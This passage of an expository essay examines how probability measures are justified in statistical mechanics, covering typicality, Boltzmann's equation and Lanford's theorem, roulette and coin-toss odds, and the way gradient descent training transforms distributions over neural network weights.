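As a decimal, this number has about eight million billion zeros before its first nonzero digit. The result hardly depends on dividing the box into two halves. If we divide it into a thousand equal cells and require the amount of gas in each to be within 1 percent of an equal share, each cell's allowed deviation is still about three million standard deviations.

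### What the account claims

A property is typical if the states that lack it form a negligible set. Werndl distinguishes a version in which this set must have measure zero from one in which its measure need only be very small. We need the second version for a gas with finitely many molecules, because the uneven states have a tiny but positive measure.

Volchan (2006), in *Probability as typicality*, argues that the measure should be used to compare the sizes of sets of states, without implying that anything in the gas is random. He gives the example of 200 tosses of a fair coin. Every sequence is equally probable, but the overwhelming majority have between 50 and 150 heads, so a sequence of 200 heads is atypical. The measure is used here to identify the properties that nearly all sequences share.

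The calculation above supports a claim about equilibrium, that the gas is evenly spread in nearly all states on the energy surface. Now suppose a partition holds the gas in the left half of the box, and we remove the partition. According to the typicality account, it is also true that nearly all the states in this starting macrostate soon evolve into ones where the gas is evenly spread. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, explains in the same way why broken glass doesn't reassemble itself. Some arrangements of its particles would make it do so, but they are an extremely small part of those that look like broken glass.

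This claim has to be about large-scale properties. Ten seconds after we remove the partition, the gas looks evenly spread, but its state still lies in the region that evolved from the starting macrostate, which takes up only a $2^{-n}$ share of the energy surface. If we could reverse every molecule's velocity at that moment, the gas would go back to the left half. Its state is therefore very unusual for the energy surface as a whole, although no ordinary measurement would reveal this. We can't infer from a gas's typical density that it is typical in every respect.

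### A class of measures instead of one

The typicality account seems to have an advantage here over the ergodic one. If it only needs to distinguish large sets from negligible ones, many measures could work. Hubert says that the same physical behaviour is typical under every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to the Liouville measure.

This is nearly right for sets of measure zero, but absolute continuity has to hold in both directions. A measure spread evenly over the left-half states is absolutely continuous with respect to the Liouville measure, yet it assigns measure zero to the set of all other states on the energy surface. If each of two measures is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, they have exactly the same sets of measure zero, so a result that holds for all states outside such a set holds under both measures. Ordinary length on the interval from 0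 to 1 and the uneven measure that the logistic map preserves are one such pair.

However, the uneven states of a gas don't have size zero. A measure can put half its weight on the states with every molecule on the left and half on the rest of the energy surface, spreading each half evenly. This measure still has the same sets of size zero as the microcanonical measure. Hubert also counts behaviour as typical when the relevant states have measure close to one, and absolute continuity isn't enough to establish typicality in this sense.

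A limit on how much the density can change would be enough. If the new measure never weights any part of the surface more than $C$ times as heavily as the old one, no set's measure can grow by more than a factor of $C$. For 1,000 molecules and the relaxed definition, a factor of about 700 could give the uneven states all of the measure. For $10^{20}$ molecules, even if $C$ were $10^{10^{15}}$, the uneven states would have a measure below $10^{-7\times10^{15}}$.

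Some ordinary-looking measures exceed even that limit. One treats the molecules as independent and gives each a 60 percent chance of being on the left. This raises the density for a molecule on the left by a factor of only 1.2, but for states with every molecule on the left, those factors multiply to $1.2^{n}$, or about $10^{8\times10^{18}}$. By this measure, nearly all states have about 60 percent of their molecules on the left.

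We can reject that measure as a description of equilibrium because the motion doesn't preserve it. In an ordinary box, a gas with a 60–40 split soon evens out. The space of states alone gives no obvious reason to reject the measure, so the choice of measure depends on the dynamics.

### Large regions do not attract

The philosophers Jos Uffink and Roman Frigg object that a macrostate's size does not explain why a system would evolve into it. In *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics* (2009), Frigg distinguishes three explanations that appeal to typicality. He rejects two because they leave out the system's dynamics and finds the third promising.

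We can see the force of this objection if we leave the partition in the box and assume it is thin enough to take up no room. The possible positions and momenta are the same as before, and so are the macrostates and their sizes. Liouville's theorem still holds, but a gas that starts on the left stays there forever. An argument based only on the sizes of the macrostates would predict that the gas spreads out with or without the partition, so it cannot be a good argument in either case.

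Dustin Lazarovici and Paula Reichert have defended the typicality account against such criticism. They see it as continuous with Boltzmann's work on collisions. On their view, a statement about typical behaviour describes what the actual laws of motion do to most starting states. This answers the charge that the account has to ignore dynamics, because the laws are already part of the explanation. Defenders of the account must still prove a substantial claim, that most states in the starting macrostate evolve towards an even spread. Whether most states do so depends on the system, as the partition shows.

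### Essential ergodicity

*Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (2020) shows that an invariant measure and one macrostate that covers nearly all of the space are enough for a system to behave almost as if it were ergodic.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the measure of the states outside the dominant macrostate. Because the measure is invariant, at each later time a system whose starting state is drawn at random from it has probability $\varepsilon$ of being outside that macrostate. The long-run share of time spent outside, averaged over all starts, is therefore also $\varepsilon$. No share is negative, so at most a fraction $1/k$ of the starts can have a share of $k\varepsilon$ or more; otherwise the average would exceed $\varepsilon$. Setting $k=1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ shows that all but a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the starts spend at least $1-\sqrt\varepsilon$ of their time in the dominant macrostate.

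With 1,000 molecules and the relaxed definition, the gas is evenly spread at least 96 percent of the time for at least 96 percent of starting states. With $10^{20}$ molecules, the exceptional fractions of time and of starting states are both below $10^{-4\times10^{15}}$. The proof requires Birkhoff's theorem that time averages exist, but not ergodicity. Conversely, if almost all trajectories spend almost all their time in some region, that region covers almost the whole space.

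*The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) uses this result to answer Frigg and Werndl. They had complained that the typicality account defines equilibrium as the largest macrostate without connecting it to thermodynamic equilibrium, the condition in which a system stays. The theorem provides that connection without the difficult proofs that ergodicity requires.

However, the box with the partition still in place satisfies both assumptions. Nearly all its states are evenly spread and remain so. The states with every molecule on the left are among the exceptions, and the theorem doesn't cover how they evolve, but we need to know that to explain why a gas spreads out after someone removes a partition. The theorem also constrains rare macrostates very little. When a macrostate has a measure of $2^{-n}$, a gas that never visits it and a gas that visits it a million times too often both count as having nearly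 the right average.

### Lanford's theorem and its extension

To prove that a particular gas approaches equilibrium, one has to follow its collisions. In 1872 Boltzmann proposed an equation for $f(t,x,v)$, the density of molecules at position $x$ with velocity $v$ at time $t$. For molecules that behave like hard balls it is

$\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial t}+v\cdot\nabla_x f=\displaystyle\iint\big(f'f'_*-ff_*\big)\,\big((v-v_*)\cdot\omega\big)_+\,d\omega\,dv_*$

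The left side describes molecules moving freely in straight lines. On the right, $ff_*$ counts collisions that knock molecules out of velocity $v$, and $f'f'_*$ counts those that knock molecules into it. The remaining factor depends on the relative velocity and on the direction $\omega$ of the line between the centres of the two colliding molecules. Its subscript means we replace negative values with zero.

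Boltzmann showed that the quantity $-\int f\log f$ never decreases under this equation, but Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. The difference comes from using products such as $ff_*$, which assumes that two molecules about to collide are statistically independent. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that nobody could derive an irreversible equation from reversible mechanics alone.

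In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the equation can nevertheless emerge from Newtonian motion. He considered $N$ hard spheres of diameter $a$ and let $N$ grow while $a$ shrank, keeping $Na^2$ fixed. The average time between a sphere's collisions, called the mean free time, then stays about the same, even though the spheres fill less and less of the space. Their starting positions and velocities are random and independent, all with the same density $f^0$, except that the spheres can't overlap. Lanford showed that, at a given time, the fraction of spheres in any region of positions and velocities approaches the value that Boltzmann's equation predicts, with the probability of a noticeable departure going to zero. This is a typicality result that takes full account of the dynamics, because it describes how nearly all starting states evolve through their actual collisions.

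*Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lanford's method covers only a small fraction of the mean free time, which is about a billionth of a second for a gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. The method expands the correlations between spheres as a series in time, and the series converges only briefly. One standard method of solving Boltzmann's equation itself has a similar limitation, because it ignores the cancellation between the gain and loss terms. The paper compares this, with some exaggeration, to solving $df/dt=f^2$. If $f$ starts at 1, the solution is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$.

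Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed this restriction. Their theorem holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a sufficiently well-behaved solution. They prove that the joint density of $s$ spheres differs from the product of $s$ separate Boltzmann densities by at most $a^\theta$, where $\theta$ is a positive constant, if $a is small enough and $s$ is at most $|\log a|$. The proof is difficult because collisions create correlations, which can affect later collisions. To show that the total effect of these correlations stays small, they record the collision histories of the relevant spheres as diagrams and cut the diagrams into simpler pieces.

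The proof is nearly 200 pages long. Bodineau and colleagues, who have worked on several special cases of the problem, published an exposition of its key ideas. They present the theorem as established and describe it as the first general advance in fifty years beyond the short times covered by Lanford's theorem.

The theorem still applies only to a very dilute gas of hard spheres in unbounded space, and it assumes that a good solution of Boltzmann's equation exists. Mathematicians know that such a solution exists for all times only in special cases, such as gases that start close to equilibrium. Even when a solution lasts forever, the proof covers a length of time that grows only like $\log|\log a|$ as the spheres' diameter $a$ shrinks. As the diameter falls from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-100}$, this expression rises from 3.1 to 5.4. Deng and colleagues do not expect this to be the best possible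 result.

### The measure is still an assumption

Lanford's theorem and its extension both assume that the spheres start out almost independent. For a large gas, this roughly means spreading probability evenly over the states with a given large-scale profile of positions and velocities. The theorems derive the consequences of such a measure without showing that it describes real gases.

To see how much this matters, suppose we let a gas evolve for a while and then reverse every velocity. Neither the motion nor the reversal can turn a set of size zero into a set of positive size, so the new distribution is absolutely continuous if the original was. But from nearly every state in the new distribution, the gas retraces its path towards its original condition. The molecules are no longer independent in the way the theorem requires, because earlier collisions have correlated their velocities,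 and these correlations now cause the gas to return. Two absolutely continuous distributions can therefore give opposite predictions about whether a gas will spread out.

To get the right prediction, we need a reason to use the first distribution rather than the second. The reversed states take up a very small fraction of their macrostate's volume, but this won't persuade someone who doubts that volume is a guide to probability.

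### Can a measure be justified by counting?

Itamar Pitowsky tries to derive the measure from counting. For sequences of $n$ zeros and ones, he takes the size of a set to be the number of sequences in it divided by $2^n$. He extends this to infinite sequences by taking limits. Each infinite sequence can be read as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, so 1000… becomes 1/2 and 0100… becomes 1/4. The measure on sequences then becomes ordinary length on the interval. Pitowsky concludes that length is the correct measure there, and he claims that other spaces reduce to this case.

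Werndl replies that there are other ways to match sequences with numbers. If we read a sequence as the binary fraction $y$ and then assign it the number $\sin^2(\pi y/2)$, the same counting argument gives the logistic map's uneven measure instead of length. Pitowsky gives no reason to prefer his matching. This is the same problem as in the cube factory, where the choice was between length and area. His argument also makes length the correct measure for the logistic map, although that map doesn't preserve length. Even for finite sequences, he assumes without argument that each one should count equally.

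### Werndl's proposal

Werndl's own justification begins with how a system might come to have its starting state. Different experimenters prepare gases differently, so she considers a class of starting distributions. She requires each distribution to satisfy Malament and Zabell's principle about small displacements. She also assumes that every open region has positive probability under at least one distribution in the class.

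She then asks for an invariant measure that gives a set measure zero exactly when every distribution in the class gives it probability zero. The microcanonical measure meets these conditions. Any other measure that meets them has the same sets of measure zero, and if the system is ergodic, there is no other. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the true starting distribution. A claim that holds for all states except a set of measure zero will hold with probability one under every distribution in the class.

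She gives a parallel argument for sets that are merely very small, which is the case that matters for a real gas. Here she requires every distribution in the class to give a high probability to every typical set. This is much harder to accept, because an experimenter who puts a gas behind a partition gives the evenly spread macrostate a probability of zero, even though it covers nearly the whole energy surface. The requirement fails if the class includes such distributions, and if the class excludes them, the argument doesn't apply to the gases whose approach to equilibrium we want to explain.

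One response is to compare only the states within the starting macrostate, as the typicality account does when it explains why a gas spreads. But a measure restricted to that macrostate isn't invariant, because the gas leaves the macrostate. Invariance alone therefore can't justify the measure, and we also need an assumption about how preparations distribute states within the macrostate. Werndl acknowledges that her premises about starting distributions are open to dispute, since we know little about those distributions.

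### Albert's postulate and the past

David Albert adds the Liouville measure to physics as a postulate, an account of the kind Meacham discusses in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*. If we know only that a system is in some region of phase space, the probability that it is in a given part of that region is that part's share of the region's Liouville measure. The postulate correctly predicts that a half-melted ice cube in hot water will soon melt completely.

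It also gives a badly wrong answer about the past. The laws of mechanics work the same way in both directions of time, so most states compatible with a half-melted ice cube evolved from lukewarm water with no ice in it. By the same reasoning, any memories we have of a larger ice cube are more likely to have arisen by chance than to be accurate. The usual remedy is the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a particular low-entropy macrostate. Spreading probability evenly over the states in that macrostate then gives the right answers about both the ice's past and its future, though some philosophers doubt that the remedy fully works.

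Meacham points out that the Past Hypothesis can't be just another hypothesis about history. The initial macrostate it posits is extremely small by the original measure, so we would have to regard the hypothesis as almost certainly false. Defenders therefore give it the status of a law. This is a large concession for an account that began with what is true of most states, because we must now accept a very atypical initial macrostate and then apply typicality within it.

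On one view, the postulate's probabilities express rational indifference, so the objections to the principle of indifference and to Jaynes apply here too. On another view, they belong to the simplest and most informative summary of what happens in the world. They then depend on actual events, but this view needs a separate principle to connect them with what we should expect. Meacham notes that this principle has no generally accepted justification either, so he doesn't think lacking one is a special problem for the principle of indifference.

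### Evidence for the measure

Another answer is that we use the measure because it works. North takes this view of probabilities based on symmetry, and Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker extend it to statistical mechanics. They argue that the appropriate measure need not be the Liouville measure and might not even be invariant. Werndl agrees with them about starting distributions, which can vary from one experiment to another, but denies that the same is true of a typicality measure, since the number of states can't change merely because they evolve. But the starting distribution determines how often gases behave in a given way, so once we separate it from the typicality measure, experience has to support the link between the two.

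Statistical mechanics predicts small fluctuations as well as average behaviour, and some of these fluctuations are visible. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Einstein derived a formula for the irregular movement of small particles suspended in a liquid. Jean Perrin later measured this movement and used the formula to work out how many molecules a volume of fluid contains. A distribution that gave the wrong frequencies for molecular motion could have failed such a test.

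Evidence of this kind can also count against the velocity-reversed distribution, since we regularly see gases spread out when someone opens a valve and don't see them gather in one half of a room. But this evidence can't single out the microcanonical measure from every competing measure. If another measure makes the uneven states of $10^{20}$ molecules a million times more probable, they are still far too improbable for anyone to observe the difference. Observation therefore supports a class of measures that agree on what people can detect, for systems that people have already watched many times.

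## Coins and roulette wheels: odds that survive a change of starting distribution

We expect a roulette wheel to land on red and black about equally often, even though we don't know exactly how the croupier's spins vary in speed. The method of arbitrary functions explains why. On a good wheel, the speeds that lead to red and those that lead to black alternate so finely that almost any distribution of speeds produces each colour about half the time. Unlike the typicality account of gases, this explanation does not require one outcome to cover nearly all the possible states.

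*On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) traces the idea to the philosopher Johannes von Kries. He reasoned that if a ball is as likely to land in one tiny sector as in its neighbour, then adding up the sectors gives red and black equal chances. He had no precise proof, but Henri Poincaré supplied one, and in the 1930s Eberhard Hopf connected the result with mixing. As *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) recounts, Poincaré had asked how we can know that two cases are equally probable, and his method answers this for a roulette wheel without any knowledge of how the croupier spins it.

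### A bound for the wheel

The simplest case is a wheel without friction. Suppose it has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, each 10 degrees wide. A croupier spins it from a known position, and 20 seconds later we read the colour at a fixed pointer. If the wheel spins half a degree per second faster, it turns 10 degrees further in that time, which brings the next sector to the pointer. The colour therefore changes each time the initial speed rises by $d=0.5$ degrees per second.

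Now suppose the density of the croupier's speeds has a single peak, of height $M$. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the speed falls in step $k$. As $k$ increases, these probabilities rise to a largest value $p_m$ and then fall. If step $m$ is red, then

$P(\text{red})-P(\text{black})=(p_m-p_{m-1}+p_{m-2}-\dots)-(p_{m+1}-p_{m+2}+\dots)$

In each bracket the terms shrink and alternate in sign, so each bracket lies between zero and its first term. The difference between red and black is therefore at most $p_m$ in size, and the same holds if step $m$ is black. A step of width $d$ under a density no higher than $M$ has a probability of at most $dM$. Since the two colours' probabilities add up to 1, we get

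$\left|P(\text{red})-\tfrac12\right|\le\dfrac{dM}{2}$

If the speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees per second, $M$ is about 0.02 and the bound is 0.005, so the probability of red is between 0.495 and 0.505. The same limits apply if we move the peak or skew the curve, as long as it still has only one peak, no higher than 0.02. We therefore don't have to decide which of these distributions is right.

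For a bell curve, the probability of red differs from 1/2 by far less than the bound, but some distributions reach the bound. For example, if the density is flat over exactly 101 steps and the first and last are red, then 51 of the steps are red and the probability of red is 51/101, or about 0.505.

Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, gives a version of this bound for densities with any number of peaks. The total variation $V$ is the sum of all the climbs and descents along the density curve. With steps of width $d$, the probability of red differs from 1/2 by at most $dV/4$. A single peak has $V=2M$, which gives the bound above. The result also holds when the starting position is uncertain, provided it is independent of the speed.

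The result fails for some distributions. A croupier whose speeds always fell in one of 50 red steps, with equal density in each, would get red every time. That density has 50 separate peaks and a total variation of 4, so the bound is 0.5, which allows any probability of red. The distribution is also absolutely continuous, so absolute continuity does not guarantee even odds at a fixed time.

Poincaré's theorem avoids this exception by letting time increase without limit. For any fixed density, the steps eventually become much narrower than its peaks, and the wheel's position approaches an even distribution over the circle. However, Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, objects that a wheel's behavior at unlimited speeds has no clear bearing on a wheel that a human spins. Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011) defends such limits as convenient approximations, justified when the real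 system is already close to the limit. The finite bound lets us check whether a real wheel is close enough.

### Tossing a coin

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an idealised coin that spins end over end and lands in the hand without bouncing. If the coin leaves the hand at upward speed $u$, spins $\omega$ times per second and lands at the same height, it makes $2u\omega/g$ turns, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. It lands with its original face up if it is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. For a coin that spends half a second in the air, the result changes each time the spin rate rises by one turn per second. When the coin is tossed higher and spins faster, smaller changes in speed or spin are enough to change the result. Keller proved that this coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite upward speed and spin (Physics Today, 2011).

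The variation between tosses comes from the people tossing the coin. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a mechanical coin flipper. When it launched a coin exactly the same way each time, the coin landed the same way. The flipper's launches all fall within one step, so the argument for even odds doesn't apply to them.

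Human tosses also wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a model of a coin that turns about a tilted axis. Picture an arrow that sticks straight up out of the face on top. During the flight this arrow sweeps around a fixed axis, always at the same angle $\psi$ to it. The arrow's vertical component is

$\cos^2\psi+\sin^2\psi\cos\varphi$

where $\varphi$ is how far around the axis the arrow has gone. In Keller's toss $\psi$ is 90 degrees, the first term vanishes, and the arrow points up for half of each turn. At any other angle the first term is positive, so the original face is on top for more than half the time. Below 45 degrees the coin never turns over at all, however much it appears to spin.

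A fast spin makes the distribution of $\varphi$ nearly uniform over the circle, for the same reason that a long wait makes the wheel's position nearly uniform, but it doesn't change $\psi$. If $\psi$ is 80 degrees, the chance of landing on the original face is 51 percent at any high speed. The motion erases some information about the starting conditions, but the odds can still depend on what it preserves. Diaconis told Science News that no amount of vigour makes a toss fair. He and his colleagues used video recordings of real tosses to estimate the same-side probability at about 51 percent.

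Most earlier records of long runs of tosses cannot be used to test this prediction, because the experimenters did not note which face was up at the start. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded the starting face for 350,757 tosses by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. Each person tossed in sequences of about 100 and chose the first starting face at random. They caught the coin in the hand and began the next toss with whichever face had just landed up. The sessions were filmed, and an audit of the videos found nothing suspicious.

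The coin landed on its starting face 178,079 times, so the estimated probability of a same-side landing is 50.8 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval from 50.6 to 50.9 percent. A model that allows for differences between people gives 51.0 percent, with a wider interval of 50.5 to 51.5 percent. Heads came up 50.0 percent of the time, with no sign that this varied from coin to coin. The same-side bias is compatible with this even split because the procedure made heads and tails the starting face about equally often. Someone who always starts with heads up should expect slightly more heads than tails.

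Each person's same-side rate fell between 48.7 and 60.1 percent, and the four highest rates all came from people with fewer than 4,000 tosses. Leaving out those four people lowers the overall estimate to 50.6 percent. The bias shrank as people kept tossing, perhaps because practice made their tosses less wobbly, though Bartoš and colleagues cannot rule out tiredness or waning attention. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results. The experiment is good evidence for a same-side bias of about the predicted size, but weaker evidence that wobble is the cause, since the videos were too poor to compare how much each person's coin wobbled.

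### Strevens and Myrvold on chance

The speed of each spin of a wheel determines its outcome, so it is not obvious what makes the probability of red 1/2. Strevens explains this probability mainly by how the wheel turns starting conditions into outcomes. He calls a device microconstant if, within every small but not too small range of starting conditions, the same share leads to a given outcome. That share, the strike ratio, is 1/2 for red on our wheel and would be 1/3 if a third of the sectors were red. If the density of speeds is nearly flat over each such range, a property he calls macroperiodicity, the probability of the outcome is close to the strike ratio.

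Strevens relies on the frequencies of spin speeds rather than assuming a probability distribution over them, since that assumption would only move the puzzle from the wheel to the croupier. In his account, red has a probability equal to the strike ratio if the speeds in nearly all long series of actual spins have frequencies that are smooth in this sense, and if this smoothness is robust. Robust means that it would also have held in other series that people could have carried out. If you had tossed a coin 500 times this afternoon, for example, the frequencies of your spin rates would almost certainly have been smooth, because of how human hands and muscles work.

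Myrvold starts from degrees of belief. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of all probability distributions over the initial state that a reasonable person could hold, given the information available. The laws of motion turn each distribution $P$ in this set into a distribution $P_T$ over the state at a later time $T$. A claim $S$ about that later state has an epistemic chance $\lambda$ if

$|P_T(S)-\lambda|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }P\text{ in }\mathcal C$

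where $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. People may disagree about the speed of the wheel and still be bound to agree about red, if they work out the consequences correctly. The value of the chance then depends largely on the physics, although its existence also depends on what people can know.

These accounts can give different probabilities when someone has better information than usual. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012) describes an experimenter with a private wheel who measured the ball's speed relative to the wheel and correctly predicted which half of the wheel the ball would fall into. On Strevens's account, the measurement does not change the probability, because the speeds across many spins are as varied as before. On Myrvold's, a reasonable person with that measurement has a much narrower distribution, so even odds may no longer be an epistemic chance relative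 to that information.

### Smooth in which variable?

Requiring the density to be smooth seems to bring back the problem of choosing a measure. Suppose we replace speed with a new variable that stretches every red step to twice its width and leaves the black steps alone. A density that is flat in this variable gives red a probability of 2/3. The same density, written in terms of speed, jumps up or down every half degree per second. We can't call a density smooth without first choosing a variable, and the laws of motion allow either description.

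An ordinary change of variable affects the odds much less here than in the cube factory. Suppose the speeds lie between 300 and 420 degrees per second. If speed has a flat density, the chance of a speed below 360 is 50 percent. If energy, which is proportional to the square of speed, has a flat density instead, that chance is 46 percent. But the probability of red is within a quarter of a percentage point of 1/2 in both cases. Only a change of variable that gives neighbouring steps very different probabilities can change the odds of red much, so we need a reason to exclude distributions that vary so sharply from one step to the next.

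Critics reply that any such reason has to come from outside the dynamics. Ismael (2009), in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, points out that deterministic laws determine which trajectories are possible but not how to divide our expectations among them, so a theory needs a measure as well as laws to make predictions from imprecise knowledge. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the method is a theorem about whatever distribution we supply, so it cannot make the resulting probabilities objective. She adds that motion is not essential. If an urn holds six numbered balls, the odd ones white, and you give each odd ball a probability of 0.1, you should give white a probability of 0.3. The urn groups many fine possibilities into a few coarse ones, as the wheel does, but without any motion.

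De Canson is right that the method needs an input, but the motion still determines how restrictive that input must be. If we read our wheel after one second instead of twenty, each step is 10 degrees per second wide, and with the same bell curve we can guarantee only that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. De Canson accepts that the method shows why some dynamics make the odds robust, but she objects to treating robustness as a kind of objectivity.

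Defenders of the method differ over where the starting distribution comes from. Strevens uses the frequencies of actual starting conditions, which people can in principle measure. Because he also requires robustness, he needs another measure to say what counts as nearly all the ways someone might have tossed the coin. He uses the standard measures of time and distance because he thinks they match what we mean by such claims, and he denies that they are physical probabilities. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow takes the starting distribution to be reasonable initial degrees of belief, as Myrvold does.

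In Myrvold's example of an unreasonable belief, you have no idea where the wheel is pointing, but you are certain that, wherever it is pointing, its speed is exactly right to bring a particular mark to the pointer in 20 seconds. Reversing the motion of an ordinary spin produces this kind of distribution, as reversing every velocity did for the gas. The laws of motion allow it, but someone watching a croupier spin the wheel has no grounds to believe it.

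The best reason to exclude such distributions is that a human hand cannot control a wheel's speed to within half a degree per second. But Diaconis's coin-tossing machine could repeat a launch precisely enough to remove the variation. So the premise is about the process that sets the starting condition, and we can check it for a particular device. This premise is easier to establish for a neural network, because programmers choose the distribution of the initial weights, but whether training removes the differences between starting points is a separate question.

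## Plain gradient descent: shrinking volume and flat minima

Training turns the programmers' distribution of starting weights into a distribution over trained networks. With small steps and no noise, it mostly just transforms the distribution they chose, rather than contributing a measure of its own as the motion of a gas does. With large steps, the weights can move chaotically, and then the measures physicists use for systems with friction become relevant.

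### How volume shrinks

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. The weights move continuously, according to

$\dot w=-\nabla L(w)$

As in phase space, a small region of starting points grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the divergence of the flow. Each weight $w_i$ moves at speed $-\partial L/\partial w_i$, so the divergence is

$-\displaystyle\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$

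The second derivatives measure how strongly the loss curves upwards in the direction of each weight. Hamilton's equations make the corresponding terms for a gas cancel, but these need not cancel. The loss $(w-3)^2$ has a second derivative of 2, so an interval of starting weights shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2t}$ as the weights approach 3. For the loss $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$ the divergence is $-4$, and a square of starting weights collapses onto the line $w_1+w_2=3$. Volume can grow for a while, for example near a peak of the loss, but runs move away from peaks and end up in valleys.

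### Every distribution over the minima is invariant

The flow might still preserve some measure other than volume. To find out, we can use the fact that the loss falls along every path at the rate

$\dfrac{dL}{dt}=-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$

Suppose we draw the weights from a probability measure that is invariant under the flow. Their distribution stays the same over time, so the average loss does too. (If that average is infinite, we can use $L/(1+L)$ instead.) But the loss never rises along the flow, and it falls wherever the gradient isn't zero. The measure must therefore put all its probability on points where the gradient is zero. The flow doesn't move those points, so every probability distribution over them is invariant.

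In an ergodic gas, only one invariant measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the microcanonical measure. A similar condition can't single out a measure for plain gradient descent, because the points with zero gradient usually have zero total volume, so no invariant measure is absolutely continuous with respect to volume.

Some of these points are saddles, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. We can often ignore them if the starting distribution has a density. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves, under certain conditions, that a bounded, connected set of saddle points attracts only a zero-volume set of starting points. The minima remain, and when they form a curve or surface, invariance gives us no reason to prefer one part of it to another, and the final distribution is just the starting distribution carried along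 the flow.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$, and we train it to return its input unchanged. A suitable loss is

$L=\dfrac{(ab-1)^2}{2}$

which is zero everywhere on the curve $ab=1$. Under gradient flow the weights obey

$\dot a=-(ab-1)\,b,\qquad \dot b=-(ab-1)\,a$

The second derivatives of the loss are $b^2$ and $a^2$, so the divergence is $-(a^2+b^2)$. Areas shrink everywhere except at the origin, which is a saddle. The flow also conserves $a^2-b^2$, which we can call the imbalance, because

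$\dfrac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2)=2a\dot a-2b\dot b=-2(ab-1)(ab-ab)=0$

This lets us find where a run ends without following its path. A run from (2, 0.1) has an imbalance of 3.99, so it ends at about (2.06, 0.49), the point on $ab=1$ with the same imbalance and positive weights. A run from (0.5, 0.5) has an imbalance of zero and ends at (1, 1).

Both of these end points are minima, and the odds of ending near one or the other depend on how we draw the starting weights. If we draw $a$ and $b$ independently from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1, about 29 percent of runs end with one weight at least twice the size of the other. If we halve the standard deviation, only about 2 percent do. Gradient flow gives no reason to call either distribution the right one.

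All the points on this curve compute the same function, so the choice among them makes no difference to what the trained network does. In other networks, the starting weights can determine how the trained network behaves on an input that training never covered. One such network has two inputs and the output $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. The network fits this example whenever the products $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ add up to 1, however that total is divided between them. Gradient flow conserves each pair's imbalance, and if $b_1=b_2=0$ at the start, the products grow in proportion to the imbalances. Starting with $a_1=2$ and $a_2=1$ gives imbalances of 4 and 1, so the products end at 0.8 and 0.2. Starting with $a_1=a_2=1$ gives 0.5 and 0.5. Both trained networks fit the example perfectly, but given the inputs 1 and 0, the first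 outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0.5.

### What larger networks conserve

Real networks have similar conserved quantities. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow keeps the difference between any two layers' sums of squared weights constant. Their proof covers several common types of network, including those built from ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If we double the weights coming into such a neuron and halve those going out, the network still computes the same function. The conserved quantity corresponding to this rescaling is the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

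*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) showed that the conservation laws usually reported for linear and ReLU networks are complete, meaning that no other independent quantity is conserved. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) explains that a quantity counts as conserved only if it stays constant for every data set, so training on one particular data set could conserve additional quantities.

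These laws hold exactly only for infinitely small steps, but they are a good approximation in practice. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) tracked the conserved quantities for 512 neurons in a three-layer ReLU network as it learned to classify handwritten digits. They stayed almost constant even with fairly large steps, and changed noticeably only when the steps were close to making training unstable. In runs with smaller steps, the final weights therefore still contain a good deal of information about the initial weights. The dynamics do not determine how much probability each set of conserved values should get, just as they do not for the separate energies of molecules in an ideal gas.

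Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero, changes this. If we add $\lambda(a^2+b^2)/2$ to the two-weight loss, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$ instead of staying constant. Only two minima remain, at $a=b=\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and at its mirror image with both signs reversed. The sign of $a+b$ at the start determines which one a run reaches. Weight decay therefore removes nearly all the influence of the starting distribution, though this may take a long time. With $\lambda=0.0001$ and steps of size 0.1, the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps to halve.

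### Momentum

Developers often add momentum to gradient descent, so that the weights keep some of their speed from one step to the next, like a ball rolling over the loss landscape with friction. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Symplectic Optimization for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, describe this with Hamilton's equations and one extra term. If $p$ is the momentum of the weights and $m$ their mass, then

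$\dot w=\dfrac{p}{m},\qquad \dot p=-\nabla L(w)-rp$

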